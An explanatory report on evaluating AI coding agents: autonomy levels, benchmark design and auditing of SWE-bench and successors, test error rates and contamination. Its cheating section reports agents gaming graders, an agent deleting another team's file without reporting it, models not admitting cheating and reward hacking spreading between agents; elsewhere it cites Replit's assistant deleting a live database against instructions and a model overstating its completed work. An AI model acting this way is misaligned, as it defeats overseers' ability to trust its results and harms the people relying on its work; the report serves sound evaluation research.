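# Measuring the reliability of AI coding agents: hallucination, context, debugging and readiness for autonomous work

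## What autonomous software development requires and what could show it

In autonomous software development, AI systems write, test and change software without a person checking every step. The tools behind it began around 2018 as autocomplete that could suggest whole functions. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives model-based estimates that, by May 2026, about 70% of a sample of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than an hour. Organisations that hand over work on this scale have to decide what a person still needs to check, and what evidence to base that decision on.

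### What a coding agent is

A small hotel's booking system, for example, might give a guest who arrives on 30 January for three nights a departure date of 33 January. The program adds the nights to the day of the month without moving on to February. The hotel's programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault.

The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as numbers. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison shows a five-word phrase becoming six tokens. Providers charge by the token. Each model has a context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. The model keeps nothing between calls, so other software has to resend the whole conversation each time.

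A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. The software that connects them is called the harness, and it supplies the model's instructions, tools and limits. When the model's output contains a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and puts the contents into the model's next input. Willison thinks a simple version of this loop needs only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more work.

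The hotel's agent begins in the repository, which holds the project's files and their change history. It finds the code that calculates departure dates and replaces the faulty addition with a proper calendar calculation. Then it runs the project's automated tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. One test might book three nights from 30 January and check that the departure date is 2 February. If the test fails, the error message goes back into the model's input and the agent tries again. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, credit this feedback loop with letting agents continue through long tasks with little human input. The agent submits the finished set of changes, called a patch, as a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

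A benchmark measures how well agents do jobs like this one, using a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule. For code, the rule usually relies on hidden tests, which the agent does not see while it works. Suppose the agent's fix assumes that every month has 31 days. The January booking is now correct, but a three-night booking from 29 April ends on 1 May instead of 2 May. If the hidden tests cover only January, the benchmark counts this wrong code as a success, which is called a false pass.

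The score also depends on parts of the system other than the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. After reviewing 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, Jarmak (2026) concludes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, for instance in how the harness retrieves files or how the test environment behaves. Changing the harness therefore creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same, and the old score may not apply to it.

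### Autonomy depends on who checks what

The hotel's programmer could approve each edit before it takes effect, read only the finished pull request, inspect one pull request in ten, or let every change go live unread. The agent could be identical in all four cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a decision separate from the agent's capability. The framework names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

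Jha and colleagues published a scale specific to coding in November 2026. It has six levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What a human still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| L1 Guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| L2 Multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes |
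| L3 Tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4 Autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result, such as a pull request |
| L5 Self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement work by itself | The policies that govern it, and exceptions |

Danger rises most sharply in the middle of the scale, at L3 and L4. At L3 the agent begins to act instead of only proposing, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine. At L4 nobody approves individual steps, and a fault can reach shared systems before anyone checks. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same product can run at L2 in the morning and at L4 overnight.

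The table has no row for checking only a sample of the agent's work, which is how a busy team is likely to loosen its checks. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind agents' work, includes sampling in its scale. The human at first applies every change, then reviews only the claims that lack verification, then audits a sample, and at the top level sets policy and reviews the audit.

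A formal approval step may also provide very little oversight in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests that appear while the agent works, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with those requests switched off. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts, so people seem to exercise much more judgement over a plan than over each command in a long series. A team that believes it works at L3 may in practice be at L4, and would then need the evidence about the agent that L4 requires.

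### Capability, reliability and readiness

An agent is capable of a task if it can ever succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time. It is ready for a class of tasks if it is reliable enough given how serious a failure would be.

The first two can differ widely. Suppose the hotel's agent fixes faults like the date bug in 75% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one good patch is about 98%, while the chance that all three are good is about 42%. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can look at three patches and choose the best, while the lower one matters to a hotel that installs every patch the agent produces.

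Progress in accuracy does not guarantee progress in reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service, and ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults into the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed but the combined reliability score improved only a little. The gap may be a different size for coding agents, because neither benchmark involves repairing a codebase, where an agent can run tests on its own work.

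Whether an agent is ready for autonomous work depends partly on the harm its mistakes could do. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Suppose the hotel's agent makes 200 changes a year and gets 90% of them right, so 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of the bad changes would miss two. These are escaped defects, faults that get past every check and reach users. With no reviewer or other check, all 20 would reach users. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the faults are. A wrong date on a confirmation email takes a phone call to fix, but a deleted bookings database could close the hotel for a week. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

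Readiness therefore depends on the class of task, and a single verdict on "the agent" has little use. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a thematic analysis of public and technical writing. Routine, well-specified changes may support more automation, while ambiguous requirements or safety-critical systems call for stronger supervision. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish its own research tasks unaided also differ by task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting a good record in one class toward another. Under the *Soei* proposal, an agent can lose a level as well as gain one,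 for example when a new version of the model performs worse on the same checks.

### Why hallucination, context and debugging are natural indicators

Measuring readiness directly would mean letting the agent work unsupervised and recording the damage it causes. Evaluators therefore look for properties they can measure beforehand that should affect the result. Three of these properties correspond to simple questions about any delegated work.

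One question is whether what the agent writes is true. A code hallucination is generated code, or a statement about code, that refers to something that does not exist or does not behave as claimed. For example, the hotel's agent might call a function named `add_nights` that does not exist, or call a real function as if it skipped the day of arrival when it does not.

Another is how much of the project the agent can take into account. The hotel's invoicing code may calculate departure dates with its own copy of the faulty formula, in a different file from the booking page. An agent that never reads that file will repair the page and leave the invoices wrong. Jha and colleagues note that modern repositories often exceed the context window, so the harness has to choose which files to give the model and may leave out a relevant one. Even text that fits may not help, because a model's effective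 context length, the longest input at which it still performs close to its level on short inputs, can be smaller than its window.

Debugging shows whether an agent can recover from its own mistakes. The agent will almost certainly make an error during a long task, and later steps will build on that error unless the agent notices it and spends a few minutes fixing it.

Each of these measures misses a different kind of failure. An agent could score perfectly on hallucination by writing very little, or by writing true statements that don't fix the fault. It could read every relevant file and still draw the wrong conclusion. Debugging depends on a signal that something is wrong. The call to `add_nights` crashes at once, so the agent corrects it, but the real function that the agent misunderstood runs without an error and returns a date one day out. Unless a test covers that case, the agent won't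 find the mistake by testing and revising.

Good scores on all three indicators would not show that an agent had understood what the request required. If the hotel charges guests who leave late for an extra night and nobody wrote the rule down, the agent can produce accurate, well-informed, fully debugged code that does the wrong thing. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* that code that passes tests is evidence of implementation skill but does not establish that an agent can understand requirements, design a system, or review or maintain code. The three indicators also don't measure consistency across repeated runs or the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate.

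### Five tests of a good indicator

A good indicator tracks the outcome that matters, leaves room for improvement, gives the same result when repeated, is hard to game, and stays comparable over time. No official checklist yet settles whether an indicator meets these criteria. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide in early 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

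**Tracking the outcome.** A benchmark stands in for real work, and its value depends on how well it does so. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between coding benchmarks and practice, compares scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repair tasks from real projects, with acceptance rates of 35–64% for about 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to public repositories. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and maintainers reject working code for many reasons. Acceptance rates also vary with the sample. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) counted pull requests in 489 popular Python repositories up to November 2025 and found that maintainers had merged 77% of those from agents, ranging from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex. An evaluator has to specify which outcome an indicator should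 predict before anyone can check whether it does.

A benchmark needs room for improvement, because once most systems score near the top, it no longer separates them, a condition known as saturation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark dead on arrival if the best model already scores 80% at launch, and recommends that the strongest models start between 0.1% and 10%. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Very low scores need checking too, since Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken if strong models fail it on every one of many attempts. A saturated set of tasks can no longer rank new agents, but a sudden drop in scores still shows that an update has damaged something.

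**Repeatability.** Average scores can be stable even when the results of individual tests vary. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) repeated its tests with three random seeds, the starting values that vary a run. Scores for the 25 ranked entries had a correlation of at least 0.98 between seeds, but only 79% of tests gave the same verdict all three times. Such a benchmark can rank agents well but give little indication of whether a particular patch will work.

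**Resistance to gaming.** An agent that can see the January test could write code that returns 2 February for that one booking and change nothing else. Hidden tests prevent this, but they do not help if the answer was in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high score shows general skill only if the model did not train on the benchmark and has learned the concept the benchmark is meant to test. The first condition is hard to verify when developers train on much of the public internet. An agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. Jarmak describes a trial with 50 tasks and four models in which one model submitted work for every task, but an independent check found that it had solved 44% of them.

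**Comparability over time.** To tell whether this year's agent is better than last year's, both need to be tested on the same tasks under the same rules. Published results often make this comparison difficult. Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports for three leading models of October 2026, but only two appeared in all three reports. Several had already been revised, so an older score under the same name may refer to different tasks.

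This last requirement conflicts with resistance to gaming. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a fixed benchmark allows controlled comparison, but its tasks and answers gradually enter the training data of newer models. New tasks avoid this problem, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. An evaluator can meet both requirements only by writing new tasks and running the older agents on them too, which costs money every time and becomes impossible once a company withdraws the older model.

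## Building a coding benchmark and checking its scores

A mistake at almost any step in building a benchmark can change the final score by more than the gap between two competing agents. Most of these mistakes have affected SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks that researchers drew from real software projects in 2023. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. It became the standard measure of progress in AI coding, but OpenAI stopped endorsing it eighteen months after its release. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that by then its scores regularly appeared in product launches, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting the tools.

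### Choosing and collecting the tasks

The builder first decides what kind of work the tasks should represent. SWE-bench covers 12 open-source Python projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 tasks. Of these, 850 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, so two projects account for more than half the score. Brand and Denain, who reviewed SWE-bench Verified for the research group Epoch AI, consider it one of the best public tests of coding agents, but limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects. A company that mostly adds features to a private Java system can't infer its own success rate from such a score.

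*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper on whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, recommends building a dataset that represents the task and acknowledging the limits of reusing old datasets. For a team testing agents on its own code, the simplest way to build a representative dataset is to draw tasks at random from last year's finished work. Choosing tasks that look easy to grade would bias the sample.

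SWE-bench collects its tasks automatically. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or change request) that a pull request later resolved. A program separates the pull request's changes to the project's own code from its changes to the tests. The code changes become the reference solution, or "gold patch", and the test changes become the hidden tests. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix.

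This is an easy way to get thousands of realistic tasks, but it can only use fixes that came with tests, so it excludes the kinds of work that programmers seldom test. The issues also come from conversations between people who could ask each other questions, so their text may leave out something the fix depended on. Both the problem and its solution are public, which raises the risk of contamination.

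The alternative is to pay engineers to write new tasks. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 open-source repositories and covered work that SWE-bench leaves out: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It has 284 tasks, about an eighth as many as SWE-bench.

### Freezing the environment and writing the instruction

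A test that passes today may fail next year because a library the software depends on has changed. Builders therefore package the project with fixed versions of everything it needs in a container, a sealed environment that behaves the same way on each run. This doesn't always work. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 16 of the 500 tasks do not run reliably on its machines, for instance because their tests need a network connection. Epoch AI leaves these out when it runs the benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Omitting 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in practice by far less, since at least one agent run had already solved 11 of them.

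The environment must also not contain the answer. CAISI, the AI centre within the US standards agency NIST, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. This can happen even on a new benchmark, so it is a separate problem from contamination of the training data. Epoch AI guards against it by blocking network access and deleting the project history that came after the issue. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a working programmer can look things up.

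Each task also needs an instruction. A short one resembles what people actually ask for, but several patches may satisfy it, and the tests have to accept all of them. A long one makes grading fairer, but it spares the agent some of the thinking an engineer would have to do. It can also be wrong. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a later suite, the instruction showed lines of a table of contents beginning with one space while the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

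A single procedural instruction can affect an agent's score. Epoch AI tells the agent not to modify the project's tests. Without this instruction, an agent might rename a function, update the visible tests to match, and then fail because the hidden tests still use the old name, even though the change could be good engineering.

### Writing hidden tests and trying them on a known fix

Each SWE-bench task has two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, the regression tests, passes on the original code and is run again after the fix to check that the patch has not broken other behavior. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

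The all-or-nothing rule matters because an agent that changes nothing would pass every regression test. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran one agent once on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it resolved only one task. Five tasks are far too few to estimate an agent's ability, and this agent could not run commands to test its own work. Still, a reader who sees a figure like 80% should check whether it is the share of tests passed or of tasks resolved.

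Builders check the tests by running them on both the original code and the reference solution. The tests for the fix should fail on the original code, and all tests should pass on the reference solution. This catches broken environments and tests that check nothing, but it does not show that the tests would accept a different correct solution.

A SWE-bench Verified task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how that goes wrong. The human who fixed the issue created a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. The task looks sound because the original code, which lacks the function, fails the tests and the reference solution passes them. However, a correct patch that uses any other name also fails. When a benchmark counts correct work as a failure, the result is called a false failure, the opposite of a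 false pass.

False failures also occur when tests check more than the instructions ask for. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's task describes only one. Agents often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

Tests that check too little produce false passes, and running the reference solution won't expose them. A builder can look for these gaps by writing deliberately incomplete patches and checking whether the tests reject them. Some qualities are hard to test at all. On the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, every model would have scored between 60% and 80% on the tests alone. Raghavendra and colleagues added a checklist of engineering requirements, such as removing code made obsolete by the change, and had a language model grade each item yes or no. Pass rates on the checklist were roughly 15 to 40 points lower than on the tests. A checklist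 can also be unfair, so three experts reviewed each task, and the team dropped any item that at least two judged invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

### Having people check each task

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench by hand. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues, unfair tests and unreliable environments. Three developers judged each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks.

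The Pylint and SymPy tasks both passed review. A reviewer can compare an issue with its tests and judge whether they seem to agree, but has to imagine the other ways a competent programmer might solve the problem. Failed attempts by strong agents provide actual examples of those other solutions. When OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in 2026, it started with the tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 separate runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one.

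### Fixing the harness, the budget and the margin of error

A harness can change how well a model performs, so a benchmark needs to keep it fixed. Epoch AI uses a simple loop with a few standard tools, a limit of 2 million tokens of new text per task, and a higher limit for re-reading earlier text. Agents rarely reach those limits unless they get stuck. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the models it retested, and its main chart now leaves out the earlier results.

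The SWE Atlas results show how much the harness alone can change a model's score. GPT-5.4 solved 43.5% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 38.0% in a minimal harness that only lets the model run commands. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 41.9% in Claude Code and 38.9% in the minimal harness. Comparing the underlying models requires the minimal-harness scores, but someone buying a product needs its score in the harness it comes with.

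Even with everything fixed, the tasks are only a sample. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 3.5 points either way for a score of 80% on 500 tasks, and more than 8 points for 70% on 113 tasks. When two agents attempt the same tasks, looking at the tasks where their results differ gives a more precise comparison.

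Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one, because runs on the same task tend to agree. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each of 284 tasks three times and report a margin of error of 3.3 points for GPT-5.4. That margin treats the 852 runs as separate tasks. If runs on the same task always agreed, the effective sample size would be 284 and the margin would be 5.8 points. The correct margin is somewhere between the two, and even with the smaller one, GPT-5.4's lead of 1.6 points over Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be chance.

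A margin of this kind doesn't account for broken tasks, which push the score in the same direction however often the evaluator repeats the test. Ganhotra therefore proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests impose, what the builders did about leaked answers, and how the agents score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contained.

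### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The benchmark was close to saturation, and OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or faults in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 23, 2026) covers 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, and finds serious faults in 59.4% of them.

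| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the issue never mentions | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue never describes | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because its model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks it did not choose may contain more. That is already well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" under the auditing programme that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. If all 82 tasks were impossible, an agent that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, so a best score of 80.9% left very little room to improve.

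OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A separate model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away in its questions. All three models could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

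The two problems make each other worse. Even a skilled agent has no way to know that the tests expect a function named `get_annotation`, but a model that has trained on the fix may produce that name anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about 6 points on the full benchmark. In one, a Django task, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1. The last few points on the benchmark therefore partly measured what was in a model's training data.

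It is still unknown how many points contamination added overall. The questioning showed that models had memorised some tasks, but not what they would have scored otherwise. The Django case is also less clear-cut than a copied solution, since an experienced Django programmer might remember the same release notes. Even so, outsiders could no longer tell how much of an 80% score came from skill and how much from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

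Ganhotra points out that researchers had seen the pattern before. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan found that models did much better on problems from two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, when those problems closely resembled text in the training data. The gap ranged from 32% to 62.5%, though some of it may arise because common problems are often easy.

### What newer suites changed

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and other groups published suites that moved further from the original method.

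| Suite | Tasks | Where the tasks come from | What the agent does | Who wrote the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Resolved issues in 12 public Python projects | Fixes an issue, usually with a small patch | The projects' programmers |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865, of which 731 are public | Change history of public and private repositories | Makes a longer change | The projects' programmers |
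| DeepSWE | 113 | New problems written for real projects in five languages | Adds a feature from a short request | The benchmark's human authors |
| ProgramBench | 200 | Open-source command-line programs | Rebuilds a program that it can run but not read | An AI agent |

SWE-bench Pro kept the automatic collection and made the tasks longer. It also divided them into groups, which the software company Tessl lists as public, held-out and commercial. Withholding tasks protects them from contamination, but most published scores use the public group, where the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

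OpenAI audited that group too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, followed by two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final decision. In the other, engineers reviewed the tasks, five to each task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and, in July 2026, withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

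The leading agent scored 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so it passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. In some cases the tests may have been too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%, so an audit run mostly by agents may miss many of the faults that inflate scores. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra complains, so others can't recalculate old results.

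People write the problems and tests for DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, instead of collecting them automatically. The solutions do not exist in the projects' history, so a model cannot have memorised them before the benchmark came out. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a comparison of new suites, the solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. Scores in that comparison ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 70% for GPT-5.5, so the suite separated models well, but 113 tasks are too few to separate models of similar ability.

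ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives the agent a working program instead of a written request. The agent can run the program and read its manual, but not its code, and must write a new version that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that an AI agent wrote the tests by exploring the original program, and that each test had to pass on the original and fail on a dummy. The agent being tested has a thousand steps and six hours. The tests check only behaviour, so a solution cannot fail because of a function's name.

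In *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, no model passed every test for any program in ProgramBench. When every agent scores zero, a benchmark can't distinguish between them, just as a saturated one can't. ProgramBench therefore also reports how many programs pass at least 95% of their tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 led on that measure with 3%. Vetto, which has released its own set of 50 similar tasks, says it added controls for duplicate tests, unfair tasks and tests that an agent can exploit. Vetto is promoting its own product, but the same kinds of fault turned up in both successors to the original SWE-bench.

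### What false passes and false failures do to a score

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and 60 are correct. The table shows the score if the tests pass 10% of the incorrect patches, fail 10% of the correct ones, or do both.

| Error in the tests | Good patches that pass | Bad patches that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 10% false passes | 60 | 4 | 64% |
| 10% false failures | 54 | 0 | 54% |
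| Both | 54 | 4 | 58% |

The two errors partly cancel, so the score is off by only 2 points. But the tests gave the wrong result for ten patches, and four of the 58 that passed are wrong. A company that installed every passing patch would install those four too, so the overall score can look accurate even when the individual results are too unreliable to act on.

The errors also make the differences between agents look smaller. If *c* is the share of patches that are truly correct, *f* the rate of false failures and *p* the rate of false passes, the score is *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*p*. With both error rates at 10%, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Its true rate is 30 points higher than that of the agent in the table, but its score is only 24 points higher. Stronger agents lose more points to false failures because more of their patches are correct, and they gain fewer from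 false passes because fewer are incorrect.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate: *c* = (score − *p*) / (1 − *f* − *p*). To estimate the error rates, people have to check random samples of both the passes and the failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding false failures but not false passes. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) examined passing patches instead, asking project maintainers whether they would accept them. The error rates can also differ between agents, for example if one has memorised the odd details that the tests demand. In that case, applying the same correction to every agent would be wrong.

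### Cheating as a measurement problem

Some false passes occur when an agent gets credit without doing the task. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent finds an answer it should not have, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the problem. Both definitions apply whether or not the agent intends to deceive, and in both cases the pass is not evidence that the agent can do the work.

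In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which this uncertainty was large enough to obscure the result. METR was estimating the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
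|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be untrue, while counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

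Cheating rates vary widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Gray Swan counts more than fooling a grader as cheating. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space was counted as cheating because it deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

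Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a company's models do not all have a high cheating rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to avoid contamination, but this also means outsiders cannot check whether the items resemble their own work.

A rate from one set of tests may not carry over to another. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations and found it in 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4 and 60 of 475 for GPT-5.6 Sol (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had METR's highest detected rate, therefore did not have the highest rate in the institute's tests. METR thinks the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

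*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no earlier submissions to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. An evaluator who lets agents share notes or read earlier attempts therefore measures something different from one who runs each agent alone, so a published cheating rate should state which setup the evaluator used.

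Finding the affected runs takes both software and people. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a language model that reads the full record of each run and marks actions that break the rules or go outside the task. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that people had already identified to estimate how many it would miss. Staff also read the records before AISI publishes a capability result. Some cheating may still go unnoticed, so AISI treats the rates it reports as lower limits.

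Asking an agent whether it cheated is not enough, because models in the institute's tests did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

Reviewers also need to record whether each attempt to cheat worked. CAISI had people confirm each successful case that its monitor flagged, and found that attempts were much more common than successes. A failed attempt doesn't change the score, but it is still a reason to supervise the agent.

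Once reviewers have confirmed which passes came from cheating, the score should be reported both with and without them. Suppose Agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by cheating, and Agent B passes 55, one by cheating. If every pass counts, A leads 60% to 55%. If the cheats count as failures, B leads 54% to 48%, and if those runs are excluded, the agents tie at about 55%. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know that the ranking depends on the scoring rule.

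## Measuring how often models invent packages, functions and files

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary coding errors by whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it refers to. If a hotel's coding agent uses a real calendar function but counts one night too many, a debugger can correct the number, so the mistake is an ordinary error. If the agent calls `add_nights`, a function that doesn't exist, the only fix is to replace the call with something real, so the mistake is a hallucination.

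How to detect a hallucination depends on what the agent invented. Some checks use a package registry, a public catalogue from which programmers install other people's code.

| What the agent invents | Example at the hotel | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A package | An install command for a calendar package that nobody has published | Look up the name in the registry |
| A file | An edit to a file that is not in the repository | Look in the repository |
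| A function or parameter | A call to `add_nights` | Compile the code, or run the line |
| A behaviour | A comment claiming that a real function skips the day of arrival | Test that exact case, or have a person read the code and its documentation |
| A test result | A report that all tests pass when none ran | Compare the report with the log of commands |

Dasu and colleagues collected 2,542 hallucinated answers from 17 models. About 47% contained code that would fail when someone tried to install, import or compile it. In another 43%, the code would run normally, and the only false part was a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation. Many of the requests asked for something mathematically impossible, which partly accounts for these shares, so everyday work may produce a different mix.

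The easiest hallucinations to count are also the easiest to block, because the same check does both. A registry lookup can count fake package names in an evaluation and stop an agent from installing them, but no such lookup exists for false claims about what a function does. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to block fake package names even earlier, while the model is generating them. A low rate of invented packages may therefore reflect the checks around the model more than the model itself.

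### Counting invented packages

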